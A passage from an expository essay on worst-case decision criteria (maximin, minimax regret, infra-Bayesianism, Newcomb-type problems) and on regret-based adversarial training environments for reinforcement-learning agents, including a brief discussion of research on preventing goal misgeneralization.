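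An agent can thus have a guarantee only against hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself. If the set contains every computable hypothesis, no computer can run the agent. This restriction does not reduce the agent's payoff in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, because the agent could not profit from following the advice of a rule that contradicts its program. In other problems, it can reduce the payoff substantially. Suppose that the known amount in the earlier bet is 0.6, and that a slow program can predict the digits of π but no hypothesis in the set can. An agent that meets the criterion may then settle for 0.6 per round, while the slow program would average 0.8 by betting whenever the digit was 1 and taking 0.6 otherwise. The theorem about guaranteed payoffs needs no restriction on the problems, but the value of the guarantee depends on the chosen time limit.

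### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), also confine the comparison to what a machine can run. Their objection to the classical ideal of rationality is that it specifies the best action at every moment without asking whether any program could find it in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. They therefore optimize over programs. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E, a program is *bounded optimal* when

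V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest value of V. But V is an average over the environments in E, so defining the best program this way assumes a distribution of problems.

They also define two weaker standards, which allow the program a machine that is faster, or has more memory, by some constant factor k:

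- In the *average-case* form, the program on the improved machine must have an expected utility at least as high as that of any other program on the original machine. This still requires a distribution.
- In the *worst-case* form, no distribution is necessary. For environments of each level of complexity, beyond some minimum, the program's lowest utility on the improved machine must be at least as high as any other program's lowest utility on the original one.

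The worst-case form amounts to maximin at each level of complexity, with an allowance for better hardware. The usual standard for algorithms is a special case. If only correct answers have value, and that value falls the later they arrive, a program meets the worst-case form exactly when its worst-case running time on large inputs is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The two forms can favour different programs. In one example, three rules need 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, running the five-second rule alone is worth 0.25 on average, and so is running the two-second rule followed by the five-second rule. If all that is known is that the deadline will fall after the first two seconds, the sequence guarantees 0.2, while the five-second rule alone guarantees nothing.

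A faster machine can sometimes make up for not knowing the distribution. Suppose the deadline is unknown, and the machine runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. The first program designed for at least the real deadline was designed for less than twice that time. Running it and all the programs before it takes less than four times the real deadline, so a machine four times as fast finishes in time. Russell and Subramanian use this construction to build a single program that meets their standard for every distribution of deadlines.

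The worst-case form has the same trouble with hopeless problems as maximin. If each level of complexity includes an environment where every program gets 0, and no program ever gets less, every program meets the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues' reservation is that bounded optimality leaves the decision problem to the agent's designer. She may find the best program very hard to identify, and if the environment responds to her choice of program, she may herself face the same paradoxes of self-reference. Their own agents are easy to construct but behave sensibly only in the long run.

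### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Bayesian learners also have guarantees relative to a set of hypotheses, but these usually require one of the hypotheses to describe the world exactly. AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel for cases where no hypothesis does. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that such cases are unavoidable because an agent has to be more complex than the hypotheses it works with, so it can't have a perfect model of itself, or of a world containing someone who simulates it.

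An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. A policy's value under the hypothesis is its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. In Kosoy's example of an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. The remaining bits may follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce.

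For example, procedure P in the first table earns 5 on every problem, while Q earns 12, 4 and 6 on problems 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a hypothesis limits problem 2 to 40 percent of future problems, with no other restriction. The worst distribution for Q is then 40 percent problem 2 and 60 percent problem 3. Q averages 5.2 under that distribution, so it is better than P. If the hypothesis places no limit on the distribution, Q's worst-case average is 4 and P is better, as under maximin. If the hypothesis allows only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

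An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses and evaluates a policy by averaging its worst-case values under those hypotheses, weighted by the prior. If the agent gives probability p to the 40 percent limit and 1 − p to the hypothesis without a limit, Q is worth 4 + 1.2p and beats P only when p is above 5/6. The prior matters less as the agent gains experience. If the world satisfies one of the hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent that can learn which ones hold will earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but it guarantees no more than the agent's security level over all possibilities. A stronger guarantee requires a more specific hypothesis, which may be false.

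A worst-case plan can look wrong once the agent updates on new information, as Lim and Park found for minimax regret. Suppose a bag holds three red balls and six others, each of them black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins $90. If it isn't, she names red or black and wins $90 if she is right. A plan to name black is worth $60 on average, whatever the mix. A plan to name red guarantees an average of only $30, because there may be no yellow balls. But if she hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately, red has a probability of at least 1/3, while black's may be 0, so the maximin choice switches to red.

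Kosoy and Appel prevent this reversal by keeping two more quantities with each distribution, the probability of reaching the current situation and the expected utility of the branches that the observation has ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, the yellow branch was worth $10y. Adding this to the value of naming black gives $60 for every y, while naming red can still give as little as $30, so the agent keeps to her plan.

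### Newcomb's problem without mispredictions

Applied directly to the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, maximin recommends taking both boxes. The recommendation changes if only correct predictions count:

| | Omega predicts one-boxing | Omega predicts two-boxing | Lowest payoff | Lowest payoff if Omega is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

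Kosoy explains to Filan that an agent that plays the game repeatedly can't use an ordinary hypothesis to represent Omega predicting its action, because in ordinary hypotheses the environment responds only to actions already taken. Kosoy instead gives the agent a hypothesis under which Omega may predict anything, but the agent passes into a state of infinite utility if its choice ever contradicts the prediction. The agent never observes anything that refutes this rule, since Omega makes no mistakes. An infinitely good outcome can't be the worst case, so the agent plans as though Omega will be right and takes one box.

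The same method works on the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where the sure option pays 1/2 regardless of the prediction and the other option pays 0 when the prediction is correct. An agent that already holds the right hypothesis takes the sure option from the first round onward.

Kosoy first introduced infinite utility as an ad hoc device. In a later version, a misprediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents a contradiction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

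One critic objected that the model includes mispredicted cases only to ignore them by giving them infinite utility. The modeller could cross out those cells instead, he argued, so the model recommends one-boxing only because the modeller built that in. He left open whether a version without infinite utility would escape the objection. Kosoy replied that the model should be judged by how a learning agent behaves. A classical reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards, can learn to one-box in the original problem, but it doesn't reach the best result in every repeated game with a predictor. An infra-Bayesian learner provably does, provided the game meets a condition that Kosoy calls pseudocausality. Her reply shows that the device is more general than crossing out cells in one table. The critic is still right that the agent needs a suitable hypothesis about the predictor from the start.

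### Choices in situations that never arise

A problem is *pseudocausal* if the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. More exactly, the condition fails when some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy. Several problems that divide other theories meet this condition:

- In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $100, and on tails it pays $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, but causal and evidential decision theory both refuse once the coin has landed heads.
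- In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A truthful predictor asks for $1,000 in a letter, which it sends either if there are termites and the agent would refuse to pay, or if there are none and she would pay. Evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. A policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.
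- The blackmail by a perfect predictor described earlier also qualifies. An agent who would pay does receive the letter, so her mistake concerns a situation that arises.

The condition fails for one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. There are four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Payoff | Worst case under the hypothesis |
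|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent would take one box on seeing it full, but Omega wrongly predicts that she would take both. Omega leaves the box empty, so she never sees a full box and never contradicts the prediction. This misprediction doesn't lead to infinite utility, so it remains a possible worst case. Under the hypothesis, the second and fourth policies are therefore equally good, although the second earns a thousand times as much.

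If the prediction instead concerns what the agent does on seeing an *empty* box, the method works. An agent who would take one box on seeing it empty proves Omega wrong if it ever sees an empty box. The method also works in the first version with a little noise. If the box is sometimes full whatever Omega predicts, the agent may discover that a prediction was wrong. The agent can supply the noise by occasionally acting at random, which slightly reduces its payoff. Kosoy tells Filan that this works but feels "a little hacky", because she sees no deeper justification for it.

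Kosoy has also argued that nobody should expect an agent to succeed in the noiseless version. A learning agent discards a hypothesis when it observes something that the hypothesis rules out, but to follow the best policy here, she says, the agent would have to keep obeying the hypothesis after such an observation. She would therefore make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair problem. The critic answered that learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but did not offer a proof. She later added that agents in an extension of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, would take one box in a repeated version of this problem, so a weaker fairness condition might be enough.

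Kosoy's argument explains why someone who takes both boxes never discovers her mistake, but it is a less convincing reason to call the problem unfair. An agent who takes one box sees a full box every time, so the supposedly impossible observation is routine for her. The problem also meets Yudkowsky's policy condition, because the payoff depends only on her policy. Pseudocausality excludes the problem because of a limit on what one kind of learner can find out, and a person choosing a procedure in advance doesn't have that limit.

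### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy told Filan in an interview that she and her colleagues had derived concrete regret bounds only for toy settings. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the work on such bounds to problems in which the state changes as the agent acts. Its analysis uses policies that choose each of A actions with a probability of at least ε/A, so that every action remains possible.

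Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they first gave it a single distribution instead of a set. On four problems with two options, or "arms", it then behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

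In the next experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round, perhaps because an opponent chooses them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps paying more. This guarantees an average of at least 0.4 and limits its regret to 0.3 per round, while always pulling arm 1 could lead to a regret of 0.5 per round.

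This is a modest success, because the classical agents in the comparison were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also does not minimize the largest regret. Pulling arm 2 with probability 5/8 would reduce the largest regret to about 0.19 per round, but would lower the guaranteed reward from 0.4 to about 0.36.

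They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent switched to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy rose above 55 percent, which is where one-boxing becomes the better choice. At 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and an evidential decision theorist would also have one-boxed.

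In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000 on each pull. The regret figures imply that this chance was about 1 percent and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and plans for the worse kind of world. It does use an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm.

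The results for the infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian agent that always takes the option with the highest expected reward were:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
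| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and far better in mostly safe ones. With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, barely helped. Its catastrophe rate was 64.5 percent.

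The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore depends on how common risky worlds are. If we treat the medians as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian agent that expects 1 percent of worlds to be risky when the true share is above about 6 percent. Someone confident that the true share is well below that would do better with the Bayesian agent, but would have to accept an occasional catastrophe.

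Aryal and colleagues note that their program handles only small hypothesis sets and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theory was motivated by situations where no hypothesis describes the world exactly, but in the trap experiment both agents knew from the start that arms could be trapped and how trapped arms worked. The only things they didn't know were how often risky worlds occurred and which arm was better. The experiment therefore doesn't test how either agent would handle a danger that the designers had left out of the hypothesis set.

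## The problem distribution that a worst-case choice implies

Someone who uses maximin or minimax regret assigns no probabilities to problems, but often makes the same choice as someone who assumes a particular problem distribution. We can work out that distribution from the payoff table.

### The best mixture of P and Q

On the three original problems, the largest regret is 1 for Q and 7 for P. An agent that may randomize can do slightly better than Q. If it runs P with probability p and Q otherwise, its expected regret is 7p on problem 1, 1 − p on problem 2 and p on problem 3. The maximum of these is minimized when 7p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/8. The expected regret is then 7/8 on problems 1 and 2, and 1/8 on problem 3.

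No mixture can do better, as weights of 1/8 on problem 1, 7/8 on problem 2 and 0 on problem 3 show. Under these weights, P's expected regret is 7 × 1/8 and Q's is 1 × 7/8, so every mixture of them also averages 7/8. A procedure that averages 7/8 must have a regret of at least 7/8 on some problem. The weights (1/8, 7/8, 0) are the least favourable distribution, which makes the lowest achievable expected regret as high as possible. Minimizing expected regret under a fixed distribution also maximizes expected performance, so the mixture is a best choice for anyone who believes these weights, as are P and Q, since all three have an expected performance of 5.

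John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two calculations always agree when the menu and the problem class are finite:

min over m of max over x of r(m, x) = max over w of min over d of Σ w(x) r(d, x)

Here m is a mixture of procedures, x a problem, w a problem distribution and d a single procedure. The agent must be free to randomize, and the problem must not depend on the outcome of that randomization. A mixture's regret on each problem must be the average of the regrets of the procedures in it. If the menu of procedures or the class of problems is infinite, a least favourable distribution may not exist unless further technical conditions hold.

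Problems that respond to the agent's probabilities can violate the averaging condition. The threshold organizer described earlier fills the opaque box only if the agent takes it with probability below 1/2. If this is the only problem in the class, the only possible distribution gives it all the weight. Minimax regret selects a probability of exactly 1/2, but a probability of 0.49 earns nearly three times as much, so no distribution makes the minimax-regret choice optimal.

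### When P drops out

The agent can now also run the specialist R, which earns 0, 14 and 0 on the three problems. Without randomization, minimax regret picks P, with a largest regret of 9. The best mixture doesn't use P. If the agent runs R with probability r and Q otherwise, its regret is 12r on problem 1 and 10(1 − r) on problem 2. These are equal when r = 5/11, which gives a largest regret of 60/11, or about 5.45. The implied weights on the problems are (5/11, 6/11, 0). Under them, Q and R each average about 7.64, and P averages only 5.

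When R is available, P isn't the best choice under any weights. P averages at least as much as R only if problem 2's weight is at most 5/14, and at least as much as Q only if that weight is at least 1/2, so it can't match both. A mixture also beats P on every problem: running Q with probability 7/8 and R with probability 1/8 earns 10.5, 5.25 and 5.25, while P earns 5 on each. An agent that can't randomize thus chooses P under minimax regret, but an agent that can randomize should never run P.

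These two facts are connected by the complete class theorem. If there are finitely many problems and the menu contains every mixture of finitely many procedures, then every admissible procedure is optimal under some problem distribution. A procedure that is optimal under none, such as P here, is therefore worse than some mixture. With infinitely many problems, the theorem holds only under further conditions, and sometimes limits of sequences of distributions must be included.

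Even given the theorem, a procedure can be optimal under some distribution and still be inadmissible. Suppose another rule matches the original mixture of P and Q on problems 1 and 2 but earns 0.5 less on problem 3. Its largest regret is still 7/8, and it ties on expected performance because problem 3 has zero weight in the distribution (1/8, 7/8, 0). Manski points out that worst-case and Bayesian criteria can both accept a dominated rule for similar reasons.

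Maximin also implies problem distributions. On the original three problems, its best choice is P alone, since mixing in Q would lower the security level. Any weights under which Q averages no more than 5 are least favourable, including putting all the weight on problem 2. If we add the hopeless problem, on which every procedure earns 0, the only least favourable distribution puts all the weight on that problem. Every procedure is optimal under that distribution, so maximin can't rank them.

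### Whether the implied weights are a belief

A critic could say that minimax regret merely hides a problem distribution. The implied weights come from the class, the menu and the payoff scale, and they can change when nobody has learned anything about how often each problem arises:

| Change to the original table | Best mixture | Implied weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P 1/8, Q 7/8 | Problem 1: 1/8; problem 2: 7/8 | 0.88 |
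| Add R to the menu | Q 6/11, R 5/11 | Problem 1: 5/11; problem 2: 6/11 | 5.45 |
| Multiply problem 2's payoffs by ten | P 10/17, Q 7/17 | Problem 1: 10/17; problem 2: 7/17 | 4.12 |
| Add a problem on which P earns 8 and Q earns 0 | P 8/15, Q 7/15 | Problem 1: 8/15; new problem: 7/15 | 3.73 |

These weights would be strange as beliefs about how often each problem will occur. When problem 2's payoffs become ten times as large, its implied weight falls from 7/8 to 7/17. The new problem in the last row receives almost half the weight, even if everyone expects it to make up only 5 percent of future problems.

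If R is a specialist that earns 100 on problem 2 and nothing on problems 1 and 3, the best mixture runs R with probability 8/9. Yet the implied weight of problem 2, the only problem where R is useful, is just 1/9. If problem 2 is a diagonal problem whose prize only R can collect, its organizer can therefore make an agent run R most of the time by raising the prize.

A defender can reply that naming a set of problems claims less than naming a distribution over them. The original mixture has a regret of at most 7/8 on every problem, so its expected regret is at most 7/8 under every distribution. Believing the weights (1/8, 7/8, 0) doesn't guarantee this, because a person who believed them could just as well run P, which has a regret of 7 on problem 1.

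Minimax regret ranks the mixture strictly above both P and Q. No distribution gives that ranking, because the mixture's expected performance always lies between theirs. The implied distribution therefore explains the agent's final choice but not its whole ranking of procedures.

The defender is right that using minimax regret doesn't commit anyone to predicting that seven problems in eight will be like problem 2, but the critic is also right that the compromise between problems doesn't reflect how common they are. A person who uses the criterion can still compare the implied weights with what she knows. If she is sure that problem 1 makes up at most 10 percent of future problems, the implied weight of 12.5 percent is too high, and she should use a criterion that takes her knowledge into account.

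### Trusting a prior in part

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, propose one such criterion for a decision-maker who has guessed a prior from experience but doesn't fully trust it. She considers only procedures whose worst result is within a chosen margin of the best possible worst result, and picks the one with the best average result under that prior.

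For example, P has the highest security level on the original problems, 5. Suppose the decision-maker thinks equal weights are a reasonable guess and will accept a security level of 4.5. She can toss a fair coin between P and Q, which averages 8.5, 4.5 and 5.5 on the three problems. This raises her expected performance under equal weights from 5 to about 6.17, and she still averages at least 4.5 if the guess is badly wrong. For each 0.1 of security she gives up, she gains about 0.23 in expected performance under equal weights, until she reaches Q, with a security level of 4 and an average of 7.33. The criterion doesn't determine how much security she should give up.

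Gamma-minimax instead replaces the guessed prior with a set of distributions, called Γ, and picks the procedure with the best worst-case average performance across the set. Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed versions of it in the mid-twentieth century. An infra-Bayesian agent with one hypothesis follows the same rule.

Suppose Γ contains every distribution in which problem 1 has at most 10 percent of the weight. The minimax-regret choice is now to run P and Q with equal probability. The worst average regret over Γ is 0.8, compared with 0.875 for the original mixture. The least favourable distribution in Γ is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so problem 3 now has some weight. If Γ instead limits problem 2 to 40 percent, the minimax-regret choice is Q alone, and the worst average regret is 0.4.

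Someone who can defend a few limits on frequencies but not an exact distribution can use those limits directly. She must believe them, because the guarantee covers only the distributions in Γ, the set that satisfies the limits.

### Computing the choice

Solving the table for P and Q takes one equation. Realistic statistical problems are much harder, and Manski suggests that technical difficulty may be one reason why research on Wald's theory had slowed by the 1960s. Two groups of economists have recently used ideas from game theory to make such problems manageable.

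Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, treat the decision as a repeated game between a policymaker and an imagined opponent called nature. Their method is based on a 1951 algorithm by Julia Robinson:

1. The policymaker picks the rule that would do best if each state of the world were as likely as nature's past choices suggest.
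2. Nature picks the state that gives the most regret against the mixture of rules the policymaker has used so far.
3. They repeat these steps many times, and the policymaker adopts the resulting mixture.

Robinson proved that, when both players have finitely many choices, the result each can secure approaches the value given by the minimax theorem. For P and Q, the policymaker would come to use P about one-eighth of the time, while nature would come to choose problem 1 about one-eighth of the time and problem 2 the rest. The algorithm therefore finds both the policymaker's mixture of P and Q and the least favourable distribution of problems.

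In the main example, a policymaker chooses between two treatments after observing 300 patients on each, and each patient's treatment either succeeds or fails. Symmetry narrows the search, but about 10^13,637 rules that don't randomize remain, too many for any computer to list. Instead, for each possible trial result, the policymaker only has to compare the two treatments' expected success rates under nature's past choices, which is an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

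After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes on a desktop computer, Guggenberger and Huang obtained a rule with a largest regret of 0.006939. At worst, the rule is expected to lose about 69 successes per 10,000 patients compared with always using the better treatment. The computed regret is slightly below the theoretical minimum of 0.006940, which no rule can beat, so the difference probably comes from rounding or from checking only a grid of possible success rates. The grid is also the method's main limitation, because its size grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. Guggenberger and Huang also give no general limit on how many rounds the algorithm needs.

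Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give such a limit for Hedge, the weight-updating algorithm described earlier. With I rules and losses between 0 and M, Hedge comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case loss after at most 2M² ln(I)/ε² steps, rounded up. The earlier figure of 1,843 steps for ten rules comes from this formula. At the same precision, even 10^13,637 rules would require only about 25 million steps, but each step would update the weight of every rule, so Hedge is more suitable for a short menu of rules.

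In an earlier version of their paper, *ϵ-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems via the Hedge Algorithm*, Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues (2024) give more detail on their application, choosing where to run an experiment. Wald had already treated the design of experiments as part of the decision problem. A policymaker in Bangladesh wants to test 30 to 45 minutes of training in mobile banking for poor rural households whose relatives have moved to a city. She can test it at only one site but wants to use the result to decide on the policy elsewhere.

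She can choose among three sites. One maximizes average welfare under a prior, another minimizes the largest regret without randomization, and the third has already hosted an experiment of this kind. The best way to randomize among them gives the highest probability to the site whose characteristics are closest, on average, to those of the places where she might introduce the policy. If one site is the closest to all of those places, it can receive almost all the probability.

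Considering fewer procedures makes the calculation easier but can change the implied distribution. Suppose the agent may run only P or Q, but regret on problem 2 is still measured against R. The best choice is then P, with a largest regret of 9, and the implied distribution puts all its weight on problem 2. If the agent may also run R, problem 1 has a weight of 5/11.

### An adversary that builds the training problems

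The least favourable distribution affects an agent more directly when the agent trains on it, because the agent learns only from the problems it encounters. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a training method based on this idea. At the time, developers often generated training environments at random, which corresponds to equal weights, or let an adversary minimize the agent's reward, which corresponds to maximin.

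PAIRED trains three programs together:

- The *adversary* builds a maze by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point.
- The *protagonist*, the agent the developers want to train, attempts the maze several times.
- The *antagonist*, a second agent, attempts the same maze.

The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising it and the protagonist for lowering it. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Since faster solutions score higher, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes become harder.

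The adversary, like Skalse's organizer, chooses a problem to target a particular agent's weaknesses. Unlike the organizer, it can only use the parameters that the developers supply, and the finished maze is the same whichever agent is inside. The protagonist can therefore learn to solve it.

If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the minimax theorem implies that the protagonist minimizes its largest possible regret. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's ability. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero.

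The trained agents attempted mazes that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED agents solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a reward-minimizing adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the others never did. Each figure comes from only 50 trials. The results were an early sign that maximizing regret produces more useful training problems than minimizing reward, but PAIRED agents still failed in most trials.

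### When the adversary stops teaching

A least favourable distribution may give zero weight to problems that the agent could still learn to solve. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. The agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. Guessing averages 0, a regret of 1 compared with an agent that knows where the goal is, and no training can reduce this regret on both mazes.

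Ordinary mazes in the same class give a reward of at most 0.9, so regret on them never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary one. An agent can fail every ordinary maze and still satisfy minimax regret. The same weakness allowed a worse result on problem 3, but it matters more here because the agent never practises on the ordinary mazes.

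Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages. Once the agent has minimized its largest regret, the method fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has used. It then removes those levels, minimizes the largest regret on the rest, and repeats. This keeps the original guarantee and breaks ties somewhat like leximin, except that it ignores levels the agent can't distinguish from earlier ones.

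In one test, an agent must choose the correct lever out of 64. If the answer is hidden, the reward is 10 or −10, and guessing has an expected regret of about 19.7. If the answer is visible, the reward is 1 or −1, so regret can't exceed 2. Ordinary regret-based training concentrates on the levels where the answer is hidden and produces agents that fail even when they can see the answer. Agents trained in stages choose correctly every time the answer is visible. In a robotics test with a similar problem, a simulated ant scored 257 on average when trained in stages, compared with −50 with ordinary training.

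Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they say it had not been a major difficulty in earlier benchmarks, possibly in part because the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the adversary to find the cases where regret is irreducible. The staged method has guarantees only at equilibrium. It also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, which may be impractical outside small environments.

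### Rare problems that reveal the wrong goal

An agent can also do well in training while learning a goal its developers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, this mistake lowers the mouse's average reward by at most 0.001, but its regret in one of those mazes can be close to 1.

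Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible result. If at most a fraction ε of mazes distinguish the two goals, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this threshold when training maximizes average reward. If training minimizes the largest regret instead, any agent that meets the threshold is within ε of the best possible average reward under every distribution over the specified mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every maze.

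The experiments partly support the theory. In the corner task, agents trained on random mazes kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked when 1 percent of mazes did. The most advanced method, using exact regret, was robust in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

With estimated regret, however, the same method did worse than random training in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests. The estimate used the highest score the agent had achieved on a level. The agent seldom scored high by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate could be low even when the true regret was large.

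Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on every level, which *TRACED* (2025) calls infeasible in complex domains. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate, combined with a new way of generating levels, consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by "learnability", which favours levels the agent solves only sometimes. That may improve training, but maximizing learnability doesn't by itself guarantee a limit on regret.

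### Who decides which environments are possible

In PAIRED, developers don't have to specify how often each maze occurs, but they do have to specify what can vary. An adversary that can only move walls will never test the agent on a slippery floor. Dennis and colleagues hope the method will reveal dangerous cases the developers hadn't considered. It can reveal unexpected combinations of the available parameters, but not cases that depend on something the developers left out.

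A language model can do some of this work. *COvolve* (2026) has language models generate both environments and policies in a zero-sum game, which could produce environments that no developer thought to list. The space of problems then depends on what the model can write and which of its programs the developers accept as valid environments.

The cheese experiments show how much a small decision about this space can matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' most advanced adversary makes random changes to existing mazes. In the main experiments, it couldn't turn a maze where both goals lead to the same behaviour into one that distinguishes them, so it had no way to find a distinguishing maze if the original set contained none. When the researchers allowed changes that could create such mazes, the same method could prevent the mistake even with none in the original set. The developers also had to supply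 a correct reward for reaching the cheese in its new position, since an adversary that measures regret with the wrong reward would train the agent towards the wrong goal.
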